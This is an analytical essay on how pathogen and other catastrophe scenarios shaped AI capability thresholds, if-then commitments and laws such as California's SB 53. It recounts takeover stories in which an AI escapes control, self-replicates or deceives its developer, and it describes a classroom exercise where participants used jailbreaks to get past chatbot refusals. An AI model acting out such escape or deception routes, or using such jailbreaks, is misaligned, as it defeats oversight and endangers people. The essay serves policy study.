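# How illustrative catastrophe examples become regulatory targets in AI policy

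## Pathogen scenarios, capability thresholds and the terms of the debate

Writers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm often use engineered pathogens as an example, and most readers immediately understand the danger of a disease deliberately made more deadly. AI companies and lawmakers have adopted rules under which developers check whether their systems could help someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. A scenario meant to illustrate a general danger may therefore become what developers test for under these rules.

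Focusing rules on one kind of weapon would make them easier to apply, because experts can test whether a model helps with that weapon and engineers can build safeguards against it. Nobody has written a comparable test for danger in general. But a model could be unable to complete any weapons task and still be dangerous in a way the testers never considered, and officials reassured by the result might not look further. People who work on AI safety disagree about the size of this benefit and this risk, and about how much the pathogen scenario shaped the rules, if at all.

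Much of the debate concerns a single case, a model that could advise a novice on making a weapon. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out the reasoning for chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would offer that expertise to anyone with access, including people who do want to make one. The danger also depends on factors outside the model, since tight enough controls on key materials could stop a novice however good the advice.

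### Frontier models and CBRN weapons

In AI, a model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which produce text. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A California Assembly committee analysis describes them as the largest and most powerful AI systems, which is close to everyday usage but too imprecise for a statute.

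California's legislators set a more precise threshold in SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a foundation model as one that a developer trains on broad data, designs for general output and can adapt to many tasks. Such a model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later rounds, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

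*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons spread disease or use toxins that living things produce. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. AI rules usually treat all four types of weapon as one category, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration did in its *Glossary*. The pathogen scenario concerns only biological weapons, so a CBRN rule covers more than the scenario, but much less than the worry that writers use the scenario to illustrate.

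### Misuse, loss of control and the general concern

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes *misuse* risks as those in which an AI system helps a person cause harm, and it studies cyberattacks and biological weapons. The novice with an AI adviser is an example, because the person intends the harm and the model supplies the knowledge.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a model might copy itself onto computers its developer cannot reach and keep operating there. Policymakers and campaigners consider both kinds of danger. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), proposals for international "red lines" on AI cover unauthorised self-replication, deception and power-seeking as well as cyberattacks and help with weapons.

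A terrorist might release a pathogen after taking a model's advice, or, in the version best known from writing on AI catastrophe, an AI system might arrange the release of the same pathogen itself. A test of how well a model advises novices is directly relevant to the first scenario. It is much less informative about the second, because whether an AI system would arrange a release unprompted depends on its tendencies as well as its knowledge.

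Misuse lends itself to calculation. Anterola and colleagues treat each way of causing harm as a separate pathway and estimate its expected yearly harm as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from one success. They work out the figure with AI and without it, take the difference, and add up the differences across all the pathways. In the novice's case a good adviser might raise N, because more people would think an attempt worthwhile, and P, because fewer of them would fail. Doubling the attempts and tripling the chance of success would multiply the expected harm by six.

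The sum covers only the pathways that someone has listed. This matters for AI systems that automate AI research, which Anterola and colleagues do not tie to any one pathway. They think such systems could worsen several other risks, including loss of control. For these systems, they propose watching for a jump in the rate of AI progress instead of calculating harm.

The *general capability concern* is the worry that a sufficiently capable AI could cause catastrophe by many routes, including ones nobody has described. People who hold it see the engineered pathogen as just one of these routes, and think blocking it would leave the others open. Even Karnofsky, who favours thresholds for specific capabilities, grants that risks no one has thought of yet may turn out to matter more than those now being studied.

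### Thresholds, commitments and tests

A *capability threshold* is a described level of AI ability at which a company or law requires stronger safeguards. A company might set one at the point where a model could give a novice a substantial chance of making a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an association of AI companies, compares capability thresholds with limits on computing power and limits on risk. A limit on computing power, like California's 10^26 operations, is fairly easy to check but a poor guide to what a model can do. A limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, directly addresses what people care about, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. Capability is a better guide to risk than computing power and is easier to measure than risk itself. It has become the usual basis for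 companies' biological thresholds, most of which are variations on the novice case.

Under an *if-then commitment*, if a model has capability X, the developer must put safeguards Y in place and delay release or further development until it has done so. In Karnofsky's example, the capability is advising a malicious person with no relevant expertise so well that the person has a substantial chance (more than 10 per cent, say) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

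Both conditions address known weaknesses. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, can remove the refusals altogether.

Such a promise appeals partly because people can accept it without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Someone who expects the capability soon will expect the promise to bring real safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away will expect the promise to require little more than some testing. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such a policy.

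An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers use evaluations to judge whether a model is close to a threshold. For example, they might ask it to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. The ideal evaluation for the novice case would compare a group trying to make a real weapon with the model's help to a group trying without it. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment, so testers substitute harmless or easier tasks.

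Karnofsky explains that the easier tasks are useful because a model that answers biology questions badly is unlikely to be a good adviser on biological weapons. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because advising a novice through a whole project is harder than answering questions. A low score can also mislead if the testers failed to get the model's best performance. Developers can allow for these errors by strengthening safeguards once results suggest that the threshold is close, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

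*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other resources available. If 30% of novices completed a harmless practice task with a model's help, and 10% did so with only an internet search, the uplift would be 20 percentage points.

The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some companies compare a model with the online resources of a fixed past year, and others with whatever is publicly available now. With a current baseline, each new model may seem to add little because the alternatives have improved too, even while a novice with AI can do more every year. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes less realistic over time. California's legislators included their own baseline in SB 53, which excludes the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation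 model.

There is also no agreement on how much uplift is too much. Every biological threshold that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed contains a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each company has to judge for itself what qualifies.

### Legible risks and the practical stakes

A *legible risk* is one that company leaders and policymakers can easily understand and see is unsolved. The novice with an AI adviser is a good example, since an official can see what could go wrong without training in computer science. The term comes from Wei Dai's essay *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a model while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well release one despite a more obscure unsolved problem.

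A companion list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives possible examples of obscure problems. One is that AI systems need to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Dai treats legibility as a matter of degree. Several readers doubted the premise about leaders, replying that companies already release models despite obvious problems.

These distinctions matter because companies use thresholds to decide which tests to run, which safeguards to build and which releases to delay. A threshold about novices and weapons creates work for biologists who write laboratory questions and engineers who block dangerous requests. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic reported that several teams, including security and the staff who attack its models to find faults, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the safeguards by the time its models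 needed them.

When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, the best models probably fell short of the novice threshold. In 2025, several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, released models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices in this way.

Some of these choices now have legal force. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow from them, and how the developer reviews both before deploying a model. Legislators defined catastrophic risk to include loss of control, but they let developers choose the thresholds. The scenario a company's staff had in mind when they drafted a threshold can therefore affect the company's legal obligations.

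Staff who work on one threshold have less time for other dangers, but this matters less when the same safeguards also protect against those dangers. Strong security for a model's weights protects against all kinds of thieves, and Karnofsky thinks such measures could plausibly help even with unforeseen risks. But a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a model from deceiving its developer.

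## Four roles a catastrophe scenario can play: example, required step, proxy and target

Whether a filter on questions about pathogens counts as a success depends on why someone brought up pathogens. Writers and regulators use catastrophe scenarios in four ways, and a short test identifies each.

An *illustrative example* makes a general claim vivid. Someone might write that a capable AI system could cause catastrophe in many ways, such as by helping a novice make a pathogen. A scenario plays this role if the conclusion still stands when the scenario is deleted. Here it does, because the claim that there are many ways to cause catastrophe doesn't depend on this one.

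A *required step* is a scenario that an argument depends on, which people in AI safety often call "load-bearing". Suppose a company's staff oppose releasing a model solely because it would help a novice make a pathogen. If a biologist then shows that the model's advice would fail in the laboratory, the staff have no argument left against the release.

A scenario serves as a *proxy* when people measure the capability it describes because they think it tracks something harder to measure. For example, a tester might reason that a model able to coach a novice through months of laboratory work could probably manage other long technical projects, and so treat its biology score as a sign of general ability.

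A *regulatory target* is the thing a rule tells people to test for, report or keep below a limit. A scenario is a target if meeting the rule counts as success whatever happens to the risk it was meant to track. For example, if a developer may release any model that cannot help the novice in the scenario, it may release one that deceives its users.

One scenario can have several of these roles at once, often harmlessly. Someone worried about novices making pathogens can sensibly target that scenario with a rule against helping them. Problems arise when regulators target a scenario that a writer offered as an example, because the writer never suggested that catastrophe couldn't happen in other ways.

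### The mail-order story in *AGI Ruin*

The story of an AI system that devises its own plan to kill everyone owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, will kill everyone if developers build it with present methods. One of his premises is that a system with enough cognitive ability and a reasonably good channel to the outside world would easily gain overwhelming capabilities independent of human infrastructure.

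The story supports this premise. An AI system gets online, orders proteins made to its own design, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine them. The result is a microscopic factory that builds machines able to copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and strike everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls the machines "diamondoid bacteria". They would spread much like a pathogen, but they are nanotechnology, machinery built on the scale of molecules. A test of what a model knows about viruses would therefore be a poor measure of whether it could design these machines.

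Yudkowsky describes the story as a "lower-bound model". A system smarter than any person could find any plan that people can find, and would pick the best one it had. Its real plan, however strange, would therefore be at least as effective as the one in the story. This reasoning holds only if the story is physically possible, since a plan that could not work sets no lower bound.

If we delete the story, the premise about power remains, and so do other dangerous abilities Yudkowsky lists, such as hacking enough computers to build a smarter successor, or manipulating people through any two-way contact. The story is an example by that test, but it is also Yudkowsky's main evidence for the premise. Someone who thinks the story's nanomachines are impossible has less reason to accept the premise, but still has to address the other abilities. Some sympathetic readers have replaced the nanomachines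 with an engineered pathogen and kept the conclusion.

Yudkowsky had by then been telling the story for sixteen years. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted in 2006 for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In that version, the mail-order proteins lead to advanced nanotechnology in about a week, which illustrates how quickly a fast digital mind might gain physical power. Yudkowsky added that such a mind, with the equivalent of nearly 20,000 years to think, might find a better way, so the chapter already treats the example as a lower bound.

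*That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky's 2008 parable, reverses the parts. Humans are the fast thinkers, living in a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens. They study the aliens, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, work out the local protein chemistry and trick one alien into mixing some vials. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The steps had hardly changed, but Yudkowsky now used them mainly to illustrate how much a powerful mind could infer from very little data.

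Critics of the early versions asked how anyone could know that even a superintelligence would solve the protein folding problem, which means working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Yudkowsky remarks that this objection became rarer after AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes very well. The objection concerned one detail and had seemed strong, but it lost much of its force after well over a decade. The later steps, especially the factory that builds better factories, remain conjecture.

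The same essay contains a clear example of a proxy. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever first builds AGI safely must use it for some act large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The essay's example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI. Yudkowsky does not recommend this. The task represents a rough level of power, slightly more than the real act would need, and Yudkowsky uses it to test AI safety proposals by asking whether they could control a system powerful enough to do it.

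However, Yudkowsky would not accept that level of power as a regulatory target. A developer could stay below it by building something weak, and Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is safe too. Building a weak system does not stop another company from building the dangerous one six months later.

### The 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...".

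The word "other" shows that the statement treats pandemics and nuclear war as dangers separate from AI. They indicate how seriously the signatories take the risk of extinction from AI. The mention of pandemics makes it easy to misremember the statement as a warning about AI-made diseases. Without the two examples, the sentence would still call for the same priority, but with less sense of scale. It describes no route from AI to extinction, so it contains no scenario to which the four roles could apply.

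This suited the organisers, who wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many others shared it. Naming a route would have required the signatories to agree on that too. The accompanying press release follows the same pattern. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, recalled that the public gave little thought to pandemics before COVID-19, and concluded that institutions should prepare for AI risks early.

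Even so, the comparison and the route soon appeared side by side. The next day Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, printed the statement and then reported an email in which Hendrycks had described "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including AI-made bioweapons. Hendrycks meant bioweapons as one example among several, but someone reading the article quickly would have seen pandemics twice in a few lines, first as a measure of the danger and then as a cause of it.

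### Predicting an outcome without the path

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, state explicitly how story and argument are related. They argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning.

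Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide claims about the future into hard calls and easy calls. In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they say that nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will choose or which will be drawn, and that this uncertainty is why we can confidently predict that the player will lose. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the idea to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win.

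The second part of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI system that escapes its developer's control. AI in Context, a video channel that retold the story, says the plot includes a global pandemic in several waves. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they chose one route arbitrarily from many, and that the arguments in the first part "are what ultimately carry the case". They are more committed to the ending, which a list of short answers on the same site describes as their best guess at what is physically possible.

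Other people's summaries of the argument support their account. In *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who mostly agrees with them, identifies three hard steps: the copies of Sable work together to gather resources, Sable gets well ahead of rival systems, and nobody notices in time to organise a response. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a sceptical review in the newsletter Understanding AI, lists a different three: people will build superhuman AI, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure it uses that power well. The reviewers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, think the thesis depends on how hard it is to give AI systems the right aims, whether a system with the wrong aims would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. None of these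 lists includes a pathogen. The pandemic is an example, and the required steps are more abstract.

If an argument does not depend on a story, the story is not evidence for it, and some critics think the argument has too little support without the story. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on vague theory, illustrated with parables and a fictional story that takes up one of its three parts. The chess comparison is open to a similar objection. People trust Stockfish to win because it has a long record of winning games in which both sides start with the same pieces. If it started with a king and two pawns against a full set, it would lose to a competent amateur. A superintelligence has no record, and nobody knows what resources it would start with. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* adds that physics limits what any intelligence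 can do, for example in energy production.

### Many routes, and whether they fail together

Sceptics can go further and argue that an AI system can cause a catastrophe only by some particular route. If biologists doubt the pathogen, chemists doubt the nanomachines and security experts doubt the hacking, replying that each was only an example doesn't help much, because the conclusion may survive if one scenario is dropped but not if all of them are.

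The usual reply is that a catastrophe needs only one route to work, so the overall case can be strong even if the case for each route is doubtful. Rob Bensinger gives this reply in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) and quotes Jack Rabuck on why the two sides misunderstand each other. After listening to a long interview with Yudkowsky, Rabuck thought the interviewer saw human extinction as requiring a series of steps, any of which could fail, while Yudkowsky saw survival that way, with most paths leading to extinction unless people managed a few very hard things.

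How much the reply achieves depends on whether the routes are independent. Suppose there are *n* routes and each has probability *p* of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten routes at 10% each, this comes to about 65%. At the other extreme, the routes all work or all fail together, perhaps because they all depend on whether intelligence can overcome practical obstacles in the physical world. The chance is then 10%, however many routes there are.

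An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose every route requires the AI system to go unnoticed until it is too late to stop it, and the chance of that is 20%. If it does go unnoticed, each route has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 20%, however many routes there are.

| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one of 10 works | Chance that at least one of 100 works |
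|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | over 99.9% |
| All need one condition with a 20% chance | 20% | 20% |
| All work or fail together | 10% | 10% |

A condition that every route shares is a required step. The many-routes reply therefore works well against someone who doubts nanotechnology, but does little against someone who doubts that an AI system could stay hidden or that its copies would cooperate. The critics of the 2025 book were mostly right to challenge the shared steps. Mowshowitz disputes the condition listed in the table, and expects that many people would suspect something was wrong but that their suspicion wouldn't change the outcome much.

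Bensinger says people often raise a version of the independence worry, that a single unnoticed mistake in reasoning might produce "correlated failures in many places at once". Bensinger has some sympathy for this worry and does not claim certainty, but thinks the core argument is simple enough to check. The argument is that AI will far exceed human ability in science and engineering, that nobody knows how to give it the intended aims, and that systems with other aims will tend to seek control of resources. But all the routes share these conditions, so adding more routes does not make the conditions more likely.

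The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky's picture of survival. If survival requires ten things to go right, each with an independent 90% chance, humanity has about a 35% chance of surviving. If all ten instead go right or wrong together, depending on whether the civilisation is competent, the chance is 90%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the outcomes have in common, which more scenarios won't settle.

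Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged, because the story comes true only if all its details do. A plot with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of happening as told. Yet people tend to judge a more detailed story as more likely because they can picture it more easily, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

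In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a particular path becomes very unlikely after a few choices, even if each choice is plausible. Elsewhere on the site, they observe that vividly imagining one path makes the danger feel more real to some people. They call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because the true future will contain oddities that no reader would believe.

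The two effects lead to opposite errors. A reader gripped by the pandemic story may overrate pandemics compared with routes that nobody has dramatised. A sceptic may multiply the probabilities of the steps, get a tiny number and treat it as the probability of catastrophe, when it is only the probability of that story. Mowshowitz expects the second error to be common, with readers dismissing the danger altogether because one part sounds silly.

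### Karnofsky's example as a usable rule

The novice with an AI adviser in Karnofsky's September 2024 paper also began as an example. Karnofsky calls it "an illustrative example" in an appendix, and the general case for if-then commitments does not depend on it. Commitments could also cover cyberattack, persuasion or high-stakes autonomous work, and Karnofsky left the criteria for choosing among subjects to a later piece. He invented the weapons commitment for clarity, without the commercial and legal considerations that affect a company's own policy.

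But Karnofsky also worked it out in enough detail for a company or a regulator to adopt. The novice has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. To find out which tests would be informative, researchers could have a human expert play a future model and advise some participants by text message, while a control group works without an adviser. Testers could use the transcripts to find where expert help matters most, then turn those moments into quick automated questions. A dedicated team would try to extract dangerous advice from the finished model, and would approve the safeguards only if it could not. Company boards and outside auditors would check that the developer kept its word. Karnofsky also sketched a timetable, with voluntary commitments first, then formal industry standards, and regulation possibly within about two years.

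In this paper, the weapons case both illustrates the general framework and is a required step in the argument for this particular commitment, because the safeguards would have no purpose if no amount of advice could get a novice to a working weapon. The tests use proxies, such as a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one, to measure the ability to advise on weapons. Karnofsky does not suggest that this ability indicates how dangerous a model is in general.

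The ability to advise on weapons is also the target. A developer whose model lacks that ability has no obligations under the commitment, whatever else the model can do. Karnofsky counts it as an advantage that the commitment would reduce the risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability" ("tripwire" is his word for the threshold).

Karnofsky does not regard passing the tests as proof of safety. He describes the work as prototyping and warns that many current tests could look ill-conceived in another year or two. He also thinks such commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. These cautions are in the discussion around the commitment, so a regulator who copied only the commitment would leave them out.

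### What a single instance can support

A writer needs only one workable route to show that AI could cause a catastrophe, but a regulator would have to rule out every route to show that it could not. A rule built on the writer's example covers only that route.

The value of such a rule depends on how much of the danger comes from the route it blocks. With ten independent routes at 10% each, blocking one lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 65% to 61%. If the pathogen route had a 30% chance and the nine others 1% each, blocking it would lower the total from 36% to 9%, and the rule would be excellent. A regulator cannot learn from the example which situation is real, because the example would be equally vivid in both.

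*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one scenario may also make another worse. For example, governments could keep the most capable models away from would-be attackers by restricting access to a few trusted parties, but those parties would then hold a great deal of power.

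## How pathogen scenarios entered AI policy documents, 2022–2024

Between September 2023 and May 2024, AI companies and governments published the first policies to treat help with weapons as a danger of frontier models. There are two accounts of where they got the idea. One is that policy staff took it from AI takeover stories like Yudkowsky's, in which an AI system makes something deadly in a laboratory, and turned it into a rule. The other is that it came from biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent and contain dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Biosecurity specialists had long worried about human attackers, and would have worried about chatbots even if nobody had written a takeover story.

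The documents mostly support the second account of the weapons rules. They focus on how much a model helps people, especially people without training, and several cover radiological weapons, which do not appear in Yudkowsky's stories. But people who worried about takeover helped design the system of thresholds that the weapons rules became part of. At least one of them, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued that work on nearer dangers such as biological misuse would be good practice for the more distant ones.

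The documents can show that biosecurity concerns were enough to produce the rules, but not that the takeover stories had no influence. Staff who had read those stories would have had no reason to cite them in a company policy or a presidential order.

### Toxic molecules and a classroom exercise

The best-known early warning came in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that drug-discovery software could also propose poisons. It involved neither chatbots nor pathogens. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) traces the work to a request from an initiative at a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The initiative asked a company that predicts toxicity by computer to examine how people might misuse such software. In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules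 that it predicted to be toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, but most were new.

The molecules were only predicted to be toxic, and making a weapon from such a prediction would take much more work. The users were also experts with specialist software. The experiment is still good evidence for the biosecurity account, because the request came from people whose job was protection against weapons. The institute's remit also shows that governments already treated these weapons as one category, so AI policymakers did not have to invent it.

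The scenario of a novice with an AI adviser came from similar concerns. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes language models, which can teach people, from biological design tools, which are closer to the software in the Swiss experiment. Its cases are real weapons programmes, including those of Iraq, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists may have failed partly because they lacked specific knowledge that a chatbot might have supplied. A chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and raise points that the user did not know to ask about. It was still unclear whether the chatbots of 2023 taught such subjects better than a search engine.

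*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023), a paper on biotechnology that can be used for good or harm, described a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four and spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four pathogens that experts already considered threatening and directed the groups to published methods and commercial suppliers. Two groups used known jailbreaks to get past occasional refusals. The third presented its questions as concern about laboratory safety and met no refusals.

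Soice and colleagues call this a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They describe no control group working without chatbots, and participants could use search engines throughout, so the results cannot show how much the chatbots added. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics beforehand. Nobody tried laboratory work, and the paper relies on what each group reported at the end of the hour.

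The paper's conclusions are also more modest in the body than in the abstract. According to the abstract, language models will make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. In the body, Soice and colleagues concede that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They also considered none of the four pathogens an especially likely source of a deliberate pandemic, because the one that would certainly cause a pandemic was too difficult for non-scientists to make, and the more accessible ones would probably not cause one even if someone released them on purpose. They thought the paper was safe to publish partly for this reason.

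People who cited the result did not always repeat these cautions. Chaudhry and Klein, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, called the exercise an experiment that "demonstrated" what untrained students could do in an hour. They used it to argue for compulsory weapons testing and limits on releasing model weights.

In both the exercise and Yudkowsky's story, someone orders biological material by post. Laboratories do order custom DNA from companies, which is a simpler explanation for the similarity than one having borrowed from the other. Soice and colleagues write that the importance of checking all such orders has been well known since 2006, the year Yudkowsky drafted the early version of the story. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the exercise, was concerned about a security gap in this existing industry and was also affiliated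 with the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on this kind of screening.

### The box of test tubes

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed US officials on how AI might help people make dangerous viruses. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that he carried a small black box holding a dozen test tubes onto the White House grounds. A chatbot had supplied the recipe for the ingredients in the tubes, which could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly.

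Reporters disagree about which chatbot was involved. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024) reproduces a longer extract from the Bloomberg story, in which Anthropic's Claude suggested the pathogen and Esvelt bought the DNA. In a later New York Times report, Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Esvelt asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for the instructions and a colleague took the box to the meeting. Both accounts agree on the main point, that people obtained the ingredients with a chatbot's help, but the episode is poor evidence of what any particular model could do in 2023.

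In the view of the chemistry blog Chemjobber, DNA in a tube was about as close to a doomsday virus as a strawberry plant, and anyone with the intent would find more useful information in a university library. The Bloomberg extract itself notes that the materials are not infectious without skilled laboratory work. The box showed that someone could choose and buy the ingredients, but not that they could do the laboratory work, which many biologists consider the hardest part. It was still a very effective way to convey the risk, because officials could see the test tubes without understanding AI or virology.

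The research behind the briefing was more systematic. According to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), Anthropic first approached Gryphon, a biosecurity research firm, which had worked with AI developers since February 2023. Its specialists wrote several dozen questions about the steps from choosing a biological agent to using it. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question accurately at least once, and some important ones nearly every time.

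The specialists then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times of versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year before would probably have found little risk, and that one done a year later might find models that could truly help an attacker. The trend worried Casagrande more than the models available at the time did. Casagrande acknowledged that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to show whether language models helped more than ordinary search.

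In December 2023, Casagrande submitted this statement to a Senate forum called "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The statement concerns only human misuse of biology, although the forum's title suggests a discussion of loss of control, since alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend.

### Amodei's three periods

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which Anthropic's chief executive gave to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, sorts the risks of AI by when they might arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI systems might know enough science for people to use them for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks came from systems that act with growing independence,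 and at the extreme might threaten humanity.

Amodei put biological weapons and AI takeover in different categories, with different causes and dates. He did not describe an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. His warning about biological weapons was based on work with outside specialists, who had found that models could fill in some of the harder steps towards a weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from this that there was a substantial risk of models filling in all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

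Amodei's testimony also connected biological misuse to long-term AI risks, which he said were too abstract and distant for policymakers to deal with easily. He suggested it might be best to approach them indirectly, through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". On this view, preventing biological misuse was worthwhile in itself and would also give governments and companies experience they might later need. Amodei had signed the extinction statement two months earlier and mentioned it in the testimony.

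In Amodei's argument, work on biological risk would help with later dangers because developers would learn to test models during training, protect their weights and delay a release when the results are bad. He did not suggest that a model's biology score would show whether it might escape control. How much of this experience carries over depends on the later danger. For example, a team that has learned to test a model's knowledge of biology has had little practice in detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions.

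Amodei wanted testers to prioritize national security risks because of their "mix of imminence and severity", and suggested that tests might also measure whether autonomous systems could escape control. The national security risks attracted far more attention than the risk of losing control. Reuters reported that senators of both parties were alarmed about malicious uses of AI and focused on the possibility of a biological attack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) also led with human intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, and mentioned long-term risks to humanity only briefly.

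### The first company frameworks

Eight weeks later, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The takeover line has its strongest documentary support here. Anthropic (2023) wrote its commitments in the spirit of a framework that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. ARC Evals, now METR, specialised in testing whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive without human help. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later used the weapons case to explain it.

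Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous biological materials. Each level describes what a model can do and how securely the company must handle it. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover pathogens that already exist, Anthropic's rules had to cover models that nobody had built.

The policy names two general sources of catastrophe: misuse and autonomous systems that act against human intentions. It first mentions CBRN weapons to illustrate misuse, which might happen "for example by helping individuals create CBRN or cyber threats". Anthropic's public announcement likewise gives bioweapons as an example of what terrorists or governments might make.

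A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, by any means, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication. The misuse condition does not mention biology, but Anthropic's staff wrote, "Our first area of effort is in evaluating bioweapons risks."

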